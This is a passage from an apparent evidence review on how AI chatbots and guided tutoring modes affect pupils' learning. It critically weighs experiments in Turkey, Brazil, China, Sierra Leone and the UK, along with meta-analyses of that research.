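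That gap shrank once participants knew they would be asked to quote from their essays, and most of them then managed it. After the second essay, four ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly, compared with two people in each of the other groups. After the third, six ChatGPT users failed, and again two in each of the other groups. With 18 people per group, chance alone would produce a gap of at least six against two in about 23% of experiments. The ChatGPT users could evidently remember more of their essays when they had a reason to, much like the people in Grinschgl and colleagues' experiment who knew about the memory test.

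Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it. Their brain connectivity was lower than the unaided group's peak, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as under-engagement after earlier reliance on AI. But it was higher than the unaided group's connectivity during its first essay. The former ChatGPT users were writing without help for the first time in the study, so they may have had less practice. They had also written about the topic before, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

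Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that the experiment attracted enormous interest, along with warnings from scientists against reading too much into it. In the most detailed critique, *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With the less strict and more usual target of 80%, it would need roughly 100, still nearly twice as many as Kosmyna and colleagues had.

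Stanković and colleagues also questioned what the brain recordings meant, since lower connectivity might reflect a change of strategy, shifting attention or lower motivation rather than less thinking. They found inconsistencies in the reporting, including a result from the fourth session that is stated one way in the results section and the opposite way in the discussion. They pointed out that repeating a sentence word for word is a poor test of whether someone understood their own argument.

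Their most interesting objection is that people who used search engines were as good at quoting as people who had no help. If relying on any outside help created cognitive debt, the search engine group should have done worse. The result fits better with the idea that the effect depends on which part of the work people hand over, since someone using Google still has to write the sentences.

Lodge and Loble also criticise general claims that ChatGPT is bad for learning, and cite Kosmyna and colleagues' work as an example. They argue that such a claim "makes no sense" without knowing what people used the tool for.

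#### "Metacognitive laziness"

In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied 117 university students writing in English as a second language. The students spent two hours reading about education and writing an essay on its future, then an hour revising it. Everyone had the same basic tools until the revision, when the researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with help from ChatGPT 4.0, a human writing expert or a set of automated checklists. The researchers had set up ChatGPT to give advice and not to write the essay, but noticed some students copying its example sentences.

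The ChatGPT group's essays improved by about two points more than those of every other group, including the one with the human expert. But its students did not learn significantly more about the subject. All four groups also scored almost the same on a test of applying their knowledge to a different field, AI in healthcare.

The ChatGPT users learned no less than the students who worked alone, though people often cite the experiment as evidence that AI harms learning. AI also had little opportunity to affect their knowledge in either direction, because all the groups did most of their reading in the first two hours, before any of them had special help. The knowledge test was also short, with only ten questions. The clearest lesson is that a better essay doesn't prove that a student learned more.

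The evidence for laziness comes from records of the students' clicks and keystrokes. During the revision, the ChatGPT users kept going back to the chatbot to improve and assess their work. Students working alone more often went back to the reading, and those with a human expert made more connections between studying the task and evaluating their essay. Fan and colleagues (2024) saw the ChatGPT users' pattern as a possible sign that they were letting the chatbot manage their work for them.

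Other parts of the records do not suggest laziness. The ChatGPT users consulted the instructions and marking criteria more than the students who worked alone, and they did no less planning or monitoring. Fan and colleagues also found no difference in motivation between the groups. They acknowledged that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness and had to infer it from patterns in the records.

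Later writers have sometimes been less cautious. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites the experiment as an indication that frequent use of generative AI for essays can foster metacognitive laziness. But Fan and colleagues gave one group of students ChatGPT for an hour and did not compare frequent users with occasional ones.

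## What experiments found when pupils were later tested without AI

The experiment closest to the comparison that interests the EEF took place at a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had nearly 1,000 pupils practise with a standard chatbot, a guided one or neither, then sit an exam without AI. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025.

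### Two chatbots in one Turkish school

The pupils were in grades 9 to 11, roughly ages 14 to 17, and took part in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher went over a topic and solved an example or two on the board, and pupils then practised on a set of problems. Finally, they closed their books and laptops and took an exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

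The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in the practice period. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. It had hidden instructions to help with the problem and do as the pupil asked.

The third group used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with much stricter instructions. It had to ask for the pupil's own work first, give only enough help to get them moving, and never supply the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct answer to each problem and a list of likely mistakes. One problem was to find the equation of a line through a given point, parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a pupil hadn't started, GPT Tutor would ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the pupil said the slope was 2, it would tell them to rearrange the equation before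 reading off the slope. The standard chatbot would usually solve the problem for them.

Staff watched the classes to make sure nobody opened another website. The table shows the average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Standard chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

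The guided chatbot more than doubled pupils' practice scores (up 127%) and made almost no difference to what they could do ten minutes later. The standard chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. That last figure sounds worse than it is, because the exam was hard and the control group's average was low. In marks, the loss was 5.4 out of 100. The standard deviation was 27.7 marks, so

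effect size = −5.4 / 27.7 = −0.19 SD.

The average pupil who had practised with the standard chatbot did better than about 42% of the control group. The margin of error for the standard chatbot's effect runs from a loss of about one mark to nearly ten. For the guided chatbot, it runs from a loss of about three marks to a gain of about two, so a small benefit or a small harm is still possible.

Pupils misjudged the chatbots' effects. Those with the standard chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guided one thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it.

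Bastani and colleagues found more evidence that pupils scored lower in the exam because they had copied the chatbot's answers than because it had taught them faulty methods. During practice, pupils lost about as many marks to the chatbot's arithmetic slips as to its errors of reasoning, although anyone following the working should have caught many of the slips. Pupils mostly asked the standard chatbot for answers, while pupils with the guided one sent more messages and, over the four sessions, increasingly tried the problems themselves. GPT-4 might have taught faulty methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers typed "What is the answer?", the message pupils sent most often. But in that case pupils should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones where its reasoning went wrong, and the researchers found no sign of this.

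This is a strong experiment, but the exam came straight after the practice, so it did not measure retention. The school was also fairly privileged. In the main sample, 77% of pupils had two parents with degrees.

The guided chatbot gave hints instead of answers, but it also had correct solutions and teachers' notes, which the standard one lacked. Some of the five-mark exam gap between the pupils who used them may therefore come from better information and not from the hints. A current model would hardly need the solutions for school maths. Copying from it would also be more rewarding, since its answers would nearly always be right.

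### A surprise test after 45 days

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited much longer before testing. He gave 120 business undergraduates in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence, and randomly assigned them to work either with ChatGPT or without any AI. About 45 days later he invited them back without saying why and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD.

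That is more than three times the loss in Turkey, but the evidence is weaker. Only 85 of the 120 students sat the test. Although similar numbers dropped out of each group, the missing students in one group may have differed from those in the other. Barcaui also did not check whether the control group avoided AI. If some of them used it, the true difference could be larger.

The test also covered all the topics, although each student had prepared a talk on only one. Students gave their talks to groups of eight to ten, so some questions may have tested what they remembered from other people's talks.

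Barcaui interprets the result as faster forgetting and draws a steeper forgetting curve for the ChatGPT group. But he did not test anyone at the end of the two weeks, and both curves start from an assumed score of 100%. The students who used ChatGPT may have forgotten more, or they may have learned less in the first place.

The students who used ChatGPT studied for an average of 3.2 hours, against 5.8 for those who didn't. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in their test results shrank from 1.10 marks out of ten to 0.65. This suggests that shorter study explains part of the loss, but the adjustment can't show exactly how much, because ChatGPT was probably the reason students stopped sooner. A teacher who made everyone study for the same length of time might see a smaller effect than one who let pupils stop when they felt finished.

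A Norwegian news item, Digi.no's *Studie*, mentions a contrasting result from research at Middlebury College in the United States. Students who used an ordinary chatbot to learn an unfamiliar topic did better on tests and were still ahead a week later. Lodge and Loble's distinction between wanting to understand and wanting to finish may explain why the results differ.

### Exam results in a Chinese county

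The same news item was mainly about a much larger study with the most alarming results. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in central China for up to 30 months. They had records of homework, monthly closed-book exams, and the national entrance exams for high school and university. In June 2025 they asked pupils whether they used generative AI and when they had started. About 80% said they used it.

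Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they spent 45 minutes on each assignment, down from 64, but their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Scores in the university and high school entrance exams fell by 18% and 24% respectively, though the full loss took about two years to appear.

Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, so Strömberg and colleagues relied on a method called difference-in-differences. They took the pupils who started in a particular month, measured how their scores changed from the month before, and subtracted the change over the same period among pupils who never started. Suppose, for example, that new users fell from 100 points to 83 while the pupils who never used AI rose from 100 to 103. The estimated effect would be

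(83 − 100) − (103 − 100) = −20 points.

Digi.no reported that AI users did 20% worse than pupils who didn't use it, without making this distinction. A simple comparison of users and non-users would have been much weaker evidence, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any constant difference between them, such as one group always having been better at maths.

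The method does not remove differences that arise at the same time as AI use. It assumes that without AI the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel, which a randomised trial doesn't need to assume. A 14-year-old who is losing interest in school, or has just got a phone, might start using a chatbot for homework and do worse in exams for other reasons. By the end, only one pupil in five had never used AI, and these pupils were the comparison group. Some of them may have had unusually strict parents.

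The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD, which would put the average AI user below about 92% of comparable pupils. Strömberg and colleagues explain that they averaged each pupil's scores over seven to nine subjects, which reduces the spread, and that the effect is about half as large when measured against the spread in a single subject. Even that smaller figure, about 0.7 SD, is more than three times the loss in the Turkish experiment.

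They also point out that their result, at 20% of the average score, is close to the Turkish one, at 17%. This comparison is not very meaningful, because the percentage depends on how hard the test is. The same loss of 5.4 marks would have been only 7% if the Turkish pupils had averaged 75.

Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, lists further weaknesses. Pupils reported their own AI use, the researchers inferred homework time from a school website, and they gave little information about the quality of the exams. The self-reporting is less serious than it sounds, because teachers told pupils to look up when they had registered with each app, and pupils who hid their use would have made the groups look more alike. The provincial entrance exams partly address the concern about exam quality. But the two-year figures depend on pupils who had started using AI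 by about June 2023, when very few did, and these early users may not have been typical.

The Chinese records are more useful for showing how teenagers use AI unsupervised. Strömberg and colleagues found that 81% of users behaved as though they were outsourcing their homework: they scored high and finished faster than the fastest pupils without AI. Users who took as long over homework as everyone else lost little in exams. The theory of offloading would predict this, though pupils who still spend an hour on an assignment they could finish in ten minutes are probably unusually conscientious.

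Estimated losses were greater for pupils in the lower secondary grades than for older pupils. The estimated loss after five months of AI use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, so pupils or teachers may be adapting.

In another observational study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) also concluded from ten years of student data that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. Agreement between two large sets of records makes coincidence less likely, but both studies could be wrong in the same direction if something else changed when students started using AI.

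### How Guided Learning works

The guided chatbot in Turkey was a research tool that no longer matches anything pupils can download. Google added a feature called Guided Learning to its ordinary Gemini app in 2025. The feature grew out of LearnLM, a family of models that Google trained for teaching and later absorbed into Gemini. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025) describes Guided Learning as combining questions with small steps, feedback that adapts to the pupil, and material such as images.

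If a pupil wants to add 2/3 and 1/4, a chatbot in standard mode would probably convert both to twelfths and give the answer, 11/12. In guided mode it might ask the pupil to try first. If the pupil makes the common mistake of adding the tops and the bottoms to get 3/7, the chatbot could ask whether that is larger or smaller than 2/3. It is smaller, but adding 1/4 should have made it larger, so the pupil has a reason to look for another method. The pupil still has to do the arithmetic and may also learn a way to check it.

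Google's records from a trial in Sierra Leone give some idea of how reliably the setting works. Of Gemini's messages, 76.4% asked questions that led pupils through a problem and 2.1% gave direct solutions, according to *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report by Google and Fab AI, an organisation that works on educational technology. Direct solutions were more common in the first week, at 7.0%. The share of conversations in which pupils sought a solution fell from 25.1% in the first week to 6.3% in the last.

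Google used another of its models to sort these messages into categories. More importantly, it had limited the pupils' accounts to Guided Learning, and teachers had written the opening prompts. Pupils can turn Guided Learning off at home, so the low rate of answer-seeking is weak evidence of what they would do there.

### The trial in Sierra Leone

The trial took place in 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District between October and December 2025. It involved 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes in grades 7 and 8. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours. The other classes had their normal lessons. The schools started at different times, so the trial lasted nine weeks.

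Gemini was only one part of those lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, the class discussed what they had found, and the teacher summed up. One pupil in each pair typed while the other took notes, and they swapped roles the next lesson. Every teacher, including those who taught only control classes, had five or six hours of training beforehand. Each school had a member of staff on site throughout the trial to charge the devices and fix technical problems.

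At the end of the trial, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher in maths than those in the control classes, after adjustment for their starting scores. If Gemini made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 3% of such trials (p = 0.029). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, so the real benefit might be tiny or very large. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, set and ran the tests, and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Pupils apparently took the tests without AI.

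The Gemini classes happened to start about 0.17 SD behind. Without adjusting for that, the difference at the end was 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. Adjusting for starting scores is normal and usually makes an estimate more accurate, but a result that is significant only after adjustment is less secure than one that is significant either way.

Dropout is a smaller worry. The 1,763 pupils include some who took only one of the two tests, and the main analysis uses the 1,423 who took both. Of the 1,547 pupils who took the first test, 124 had dropped out by the second. They made up 9.3% of the control group and 6.7% of the Gemini group, a statistically significant difference. Pupils with weaker maths were more likely to leave, so the control group probably lost a few more of its low scorers, which would tend to understate any benefit from Gemini. A further 214 pupils joined after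 the first test, so the main analysis excludes them.

The results differed widely between grades. Grade 8 pupils with Gemini gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than the control group, by 0.078 SD. There were only 16 grade 7 classes, too few to be confident that Gemini harmed anyone, but all of the measured benefit came from the older pupils. Gemini also helped stronger pupils more. The estimated gain was 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and 0.06 SD for a pupil who started one below. Teachers reported gaps in pupils' reading and digital skills, which might explain part of this difference. For a charity concerned with disadvantaged pupils, the smaller gain among weaker pupils is probably the most worrying result in the report.

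*Teaching with Gemini* also estimates that pupils who completed the full 12 hours gained 0.380 SD. The reasoning is roughly that 69.0% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached 12 hours, so the average gain for everyone understates the gain for those who did:

0.258 / 0.690 = 0.37 SD.

The final figure differs slightly because of other adjustments. This method assumes that only pupils who reached 12 hours benefited, so a pupil who did 11 hours would have gained nothing. The researchers also estimated a gain of 0.016 SD per hour of use, which comes to only 0.19 SD for 12 hours if every hour adds the same amount. The intention-to-treat effect of 0.258 SD compares the classes as the researchers assigned them. It depends on neither assumption, so it is the one to quote.

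#### Years of progress

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning in eight weeks. The researchers based this conversion on figures for low- and middle-income countries, and the result implies that they took a normal year's progress to be between 0.15 and 0.22 SD. Pupils who usually learn more in a year would need a larger gain to be "a year" ahead. The control classes' scores rose by less than 0.01 SD over the trial, and a class in England with a good maths teacher would be harder to beat.

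#### Google as developer and evaluator

Google makes Gemini, led the research, helped to pay for it through its charitable arm, and employs the person who led the writing of the report. The Gates Foundation also funded the research. Fab AI led the evaluation, and its staff registered the design publicly before the lessons began, which makes it harder to change the main outcome afterwards. These arrangements, together with the independent testing, are much better than a company evaluating its own product. Google also published the poor result for grade 7, though Ghahramani's announcement omits it.

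The researchers had planned to analyse five areas of maths separately, but decided that the test had too few questions on each. They also changed how they compared the two grades. Both decisions seem reasonable, and the report explains them. A replication by people with no stake in Gemini would still be more convincing, and the EEF's maths trial should partly provide one.

### Human tutors and AI in UK schools

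Google had already worked with Eedi, which runs an online maths platform, on a trial in Britain. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports results for 165 pupils in Years 9 and 10, the same year groups as in the EEF's trials, at five secondary schools over seven weeks. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered help. Ninety-one pupils, chosen at random, always got a pre-written hint. The other 74 chatted online with either a human tutor or LearnLM, chosen at random each time.

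A qualified teacher read each of LearnLM's messages before it went to a pupil and could change or replace it, so the trial tested AI and teachers working together. The teachers approved 74.4% of the messages unchanged. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful in 3,617 messages.

Eedi said in its press release that tutors had made no edits, or changed only one or two characters, in 82.3% of messages. The report's figure is 76.4%. Eedi seems to have mistakenly added 7.9 points to the 74.4% of messages that tutors left unedited. One- and two-character changes made up 7.9% of the *edited* messages, which is only 2% of all messages.

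The best measure of learning was the first question on the next topic, which pupils answered before they had any help with it. Pupils got it right 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. LearnLM's advantage of ten percentage points over written hints is well supported, but its advantage of 5.5 points over human tutors is not. The 95% interval for the comparison with tutors runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so LearnLM may have been no better than the tutors or slightly worse. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better than human tutors at 93.6%.

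The next topic usually followed soon afterwards, so the trial does not show whether pupils remembered anything weeks later. Pupils in the chat group also moved between human tutors and LearnLM from one session to the next, so it is impossible to separate the long-term effects of each. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM, and using them in their own sessions would have narrowed the gap between tutors and LearnLM. However, the written hints were a fairly demanding comparison, because Eedi's questions, videos and hints had produced two to four months of extra progress in a year in an earlier trial with 2,901 pupils.

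The teachers made edits that show a weakness of guided mode that average scores would not reveal. They adjusted the pace in 44.3% of cases, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. One tutor described a child who had found the right answer and, when asked to explain it, said, "Can I go now?" Without a teacher to step in, LearnLM might not have let the child go.

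Eedi's chief executive called the results "definitive proof" that AI could safely match one-to-one teaching. That is far too strong a claim for a trial with 165 pupils in which a teacher checked every message. *Launched*, Eedi's announcement of a second trial with Google DeepMind, more cautiously described the findings as "signposts, not conclusions".

This second trial is much bigger, with 1,525 pupils in Years 8 to 10 at ten UK schools, and lasts 12 weeks. Some pupils get practice questions and recorded videos, and some get a human tutor. Two other groups get an AI tutor, and in one of these the tutor also has information about the individual pupil. The final measure is a standardised maths test from another company, which is clearly better than using the platform's own questions. Eedi planned to share the results in summer 2026. They won't show how AI tutoring works without supervision,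 because a human again checks every AI message.

### Guided mode, teachers and country

The table sets the randomised trials side by side. A minus sign means that pupils or students with AI did worse.

| Trial | AI | Teachers' part | Alternative | Unaided test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | Standard | Taught the topic first | Practice with a textbook | Same session | −0.19 SD |
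| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | Guided | Taught the topic and wrote notes for the AI | Practice with a textbook | Same session | −0.01 SD |
| Barcaui, Brazil | Standard | None | Study without AI | 45 days later | −0.68 SD |
| *Teaching with Gemini*, Sierra Leone | Guided | Planned and led each lesson | Normal lessons | End of trial | +0.26 SD |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, UK | Guided | Checked every message | Written hints | Next topic | +10 points |

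The guided chatbot in Turkey greatly raised pupils' practice scores but did not raise their exam scores. Similarly, in the essay experiment by Fan and colleagues (2024), AI improved participants' work without increasing their learning. It is fairly likely that pupils learn less when they can ask for answers during practice, though only one good school experiment shows this directly. The Chinese results suggest that the same happens with homework on a large scale, but the size of the loss remains very uncertain.

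In Turkey, guided mode avoided the harm that the standard chatbot did, but pupils learned no more than they would have with a textbook. Among the school trials, only those in which teachers led the lessons or checked the messages found a clear gain. Perhaps guided mode works and the Turkish sessions were too short to show it. Or perhaps teachers produced most of the gain, and Gemini gave them a reason to plan their lessons carefully and get pupils talking to each other.

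Strömberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Kestin and others in which first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. This result may not apply to school pupils, because Harvard students are highly motivated and a 14-year-old may need an adult in the room to get the same benefit.

"Guided" also covers a range of designs. The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, describes a trial in which every student had the same AI tutor, which would not give away answers. Half worked through a fixed set of problems, and the others got problems that became easier or harder depending on how they were doing. The second group did better in the final exam. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the tutor itself helped, but it does show that lessons using the same guided chatbot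 can have different results.

The country matters partly because it affects what pupils would be doing without AI. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas, so an hour with Gemini may replace a weaker lesson there than in England. That would make the gain smaller in English schools. But English pupils generally have more experience with computers and are more likely to read the language of the lesson fluently, which could make the gain larger. The existing trials can't show which effect is stronger.

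Researchers could separate the effect of guided mode from the effect of teaching by giving similar classes the same lesson plans and having some use Gemini in guided mode, some use it in standard mode, and the rest use no AI. The trial in Sierra Leone had no group that used standard Gemini and none that did the same structured pair work without AI. Researchers can't assign pupils to countries at random, so they can only learn how much the country matters by repeating the trial elsewhere, which Google says it is already doing in several countries.

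## How large the evidence gap is

By the end of June 2026, a research library at Stanford University held 1,686 papers on AI relevant to schools, and dozens of reviews had pooled the results of such studies, mostly finding large benefits. The EEF is therefore wrong about the quantity of research when it says that evidence on how AI affects learning "has barely begun", especially for pupils under 16. Its claim is much more accurate for good evidence on younger teenagers.

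### From 1,686 papers to 52

The library belongs to SCALE, a Stanford research initiative. For their March 2026 review, Fesler and colleagues went through the 818 papers it held in October 2025 and found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. For the update that SCALE published on 10 November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues examined 868 newer papers, of which 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash rated 185 of these from 1 to 3 on criteria such as whether the groups were similar at the start and whether the test was reliable, and a 1 on any criterion ruled a paper out. Researchers then read the 81 that passed, along with 16 late additions, and kept 32.

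That made 52 papers in all, about 3% of the library. Forty-two of them concern AI that students use.

The library consists mainly of preprints, so the reviews may miss good work in journals. Gemini may also have rejected some sound studies before anyone read them. Studies had to make a fair comparison but did not have to be large, and one of the 32 new ones had only 20 students. The March list included Kosmyna and colleagues' brain experiment. Both reviews report its dramatic result from the first essay but leave out the much smaller gap after the second.

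Only 17 of the 42 student studies involved school pupils, and eight of those worked with year groups in which pupils are normally under 16. The table lists all eight.

| Pupils | AI | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 344 in Year 10 | GPT-3.5 chatbot | Taking notes | Notes did better, with or without the chatbot |
| UK, 165 in Years 9 and 10 | LearnLM, checked by tutors | Human tutors | LearnLM did at least as well |
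| Germany, 273 in grade 9 | Customised chatbot | Hints or a textbook page | Less mental effort than with the textbook |
| Germany, 241 in grades 7 to 9 | ChatGPT with study prompts | Ordinary ChatGPT | No significant difference in knowledge |
| Sierra Leone, 1,423 in grades 7 and 8 | Gemini's Guided Learning | Normal lessons | Higher maths scores |
| US, 6,997 in grades 6 to 8 | AI tutor on a maths platform | Same platform, no tutor | No overall gain on a later test |
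| US, 2,045 in grade 6 | Coursemojo, a reading and writing tool | Normal lessons | Higher state test scores |
| US, 2,771 in grade 6 | Coursemojo | Normal lessons | Higher scores on one test but not another |

Three of the eight studies used a general-purpose chatbot or its study mode. In one, the German experiment with study prompts, every pupil had ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT helped. That leaves the Sierra Leone trial and the English experiment by Kreijkes and others. The English experiment comes closest to what the EEF wants to know.

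The English pupils studied two passages using the chatbot, their own notes or both. Those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered least, although pupils preferred it and thought it more helpful. But the chatbot used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Note-taking is also a good way to study, so the chatbot might have compared better with simply reading the passages, which is what many pupils would otherwise do.

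### What changed between March and November

In March, Fesler and colleagues thought tutoring chatbots might be more effective than general ones, mainly because of the Turkish experiment. The newer studies make that less certain. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5. Those who immediately saw the correct answer and an explanation scored higher on a test afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints.

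Two other experiments with American university students tested the timing of help. One made students try a task before they could use the AI, and the other had the AI offer help without being asked. Neither produced a significant gain in learning. The theory of desirable difficulties predicts a benefit from trying first, so the first result counts slightly against it, but that experiment had only 97 students. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the guidance may matter more than the type of tool. For example, the guided chatbot in Turkey had teachers' notes to work from, unlike the chatbots in the newer studies.

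The evidence on general-purpose chatbots has also become more favourable. The March review included two studies in which students who had used a chatbot did worse when they then worked without AI. The November review added two in which American undergraduates did better. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes one of these, an experiment at Middlebury College. It gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later.

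These students used AI very differently from the pupils in Turkey, who mostly asked the standard chatbot for answers. Contractor and Reyes read the students' ChatGPT logs and found that 61% of AI users mainly worked with it, typically by asking for explanations, while only 9% mainly had it do the work. The students were in a supervised room and their earnings depended on their performance, so they had more reason to ask for explanations than a 14-year-old with homework to finish.

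The time limit also affects what an experiment can measure. Both groups at Middlebury spent about the same time learning, but in Barcaui's experiment in Brazil, students with ChatGPT stopped much sooner. An experiment that fixes the study time can show whether students learn more in an hour with AI than in an hour without it, but it can't measure any learning lost by stopping early.

As in March, Walker and colleagues found that students can learn less when AI produces their work, and that students often enjoy AI without learning more from it. They found little new evidence on whether AI widens or narrows inequalities. In the American studies where a gain lasted, researchers had checked for it only three days to a week later. The largest new experiment on school pupils, with 6,997 Americans, found no overall gain on its delayed test.

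### Counting the positive studies

Six days after the Stanford update, the economist David Deming published a more optimistic reading of the evidence, *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026). In January 2026 he had argued that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November he had read 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and become more hopeful. He classed 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative.

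This is useful evidence against the idea that AI always harms learning. It says less about how much AI helps, because a count gives a tiny experiment the same weight as a huge one. Suppose three studies of 40 pupils each find a gain of 0.5 SD, and one study of 4,000 pupils finds a loss of 0.1 SD. Three out of four are positive, but if each study counts in proportion to its pupils, the average is

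(3 × 40 × 0.5 − 4,000 × 0.1) / 4,120 = −0.08 SD.

Deming's 75 studies cover feedback and writing as well as learning, so a "positive" result does not necessarily mean that anyone did better on a test taken without AI.

Deming considered whether publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than disappointing ones, might explain the pattern. One safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers publicly post their plan before they collect data. Deming could confirm that 14 of the studies were preregistered. Nine of these (64%) were positive, almost the same share as among all 75 studies (65%), and he concluded that publication bias was probably not a serious problem.

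Fourteen studies are too few to support that conclusion. If the true share of positive results among preregistered studies were 50%, a sample of 14 would include nine or more positive ones about 21% of the time. The 95% confidence interval around Deming's 64% runs from roughly 35% to 87%, which is consistent with either a great deal of bias or none.

Preregistration also doesn't guarantee that results will appear. A team can post a plan, find no effect and move on without reporting it. Deming could read only studies that had been released, so the nine out of 14 leave out any registered study that its researchers abandoned. A better check would list every planned experiment on AI and learning in the registry, then find out how many reported results and what they were.

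Journals seem to have encouraged positive findings. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana who audited the field, found that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits (Barshay, 2026, *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*). Deming suspects that any bias is towards negative findings, since negative studies attract more press coverage, but newspapers can only cover research that exists.

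O'Neill is also averaging the results of 44 well-designed experiments. According to The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026), the effects range from very helpful to very harmful, and his preliminary average is roughly zero. This could be consistent with Deming's count if the positive effects were smaller than the negative ones, or if O'Neill and Deming chose different studies.

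### Why pooled results look so good

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The appendix of existing research in the EEF's call for bids includes meta-analyses by Zhu, Ma and Zhong, Han, and Dong, all of which report gains. Such results are common. *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance*, which pooled 19 studies, found an effect of 0.683 SD. Another from 2026, by Gençdal and Çoğaltay, found 0.80 SD, which would put the average AI user ahead of about 79% of the control group. Few changes to teaching have effects nearly that large.

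In *Why This AI Meta-Analysis Tells Us Less Than It Seems*, the blogger Pedro (2026) thought Gençdal and Çoğaltay had done careful work with weak evidence. Their meta-analysis combined studies of generative AI, older tutoring systems and adaptive learning platforms, which have little in common as ways of teaching. A school can't use an average across all of them to decide whether to let pupils revise with ChatGPT.

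#### What the studies measured

The choice of measure can make a loss look like a gain. A meta-analysis that used practice scores from the Turkish experiment would record the standard chatbot as a success. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, analysed productivity and learning separately. It found a small average effect on learning, between 0.06 and 0.21 SD depending on which study the researchers left out.

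Some of the studies in these reviews did not measure learning. Barshay describes one in which students who chatted with a bot reported feeling less anxious, a result that does not belong in an average of test scores.

Researchers can also make AI look good by using an undemanding test. *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* found an average effect of 0.984 SD on tests that researchers had written themselves and 0.557 SD on standardised ones. The researchers' own tests may have matched the lessons better, so the gap does not prove that they were unfair, but it does make the larger figure a poor guide to how pupils would do in a GCSE.

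#### What the AI was compared with

In many comparisons, the groups differed in more than whether they used AI. In another of Barshay's examples, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. The extra teaching could explain the whole difference. *Color Me Confounded*, a review of experiments on ChatGPT, found this kind of problem in many of the comparisons that favoured the chatbot, along with missing information about how each group was taught.

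Poor comparisons can also hide a benefit. Contractor and Reyes point out that several experiments compare AI with another good way of learning, such as note-taking or an active class. A chatbot that is less effective than a skilled teacher may still be better than what a pupil has at home.

Most of the research is on university students, who may handle AI better than schoolchildren do. Many of the studies were also short, so their results may include a novelty effect that would fade over a term.

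#### Results that never appeared

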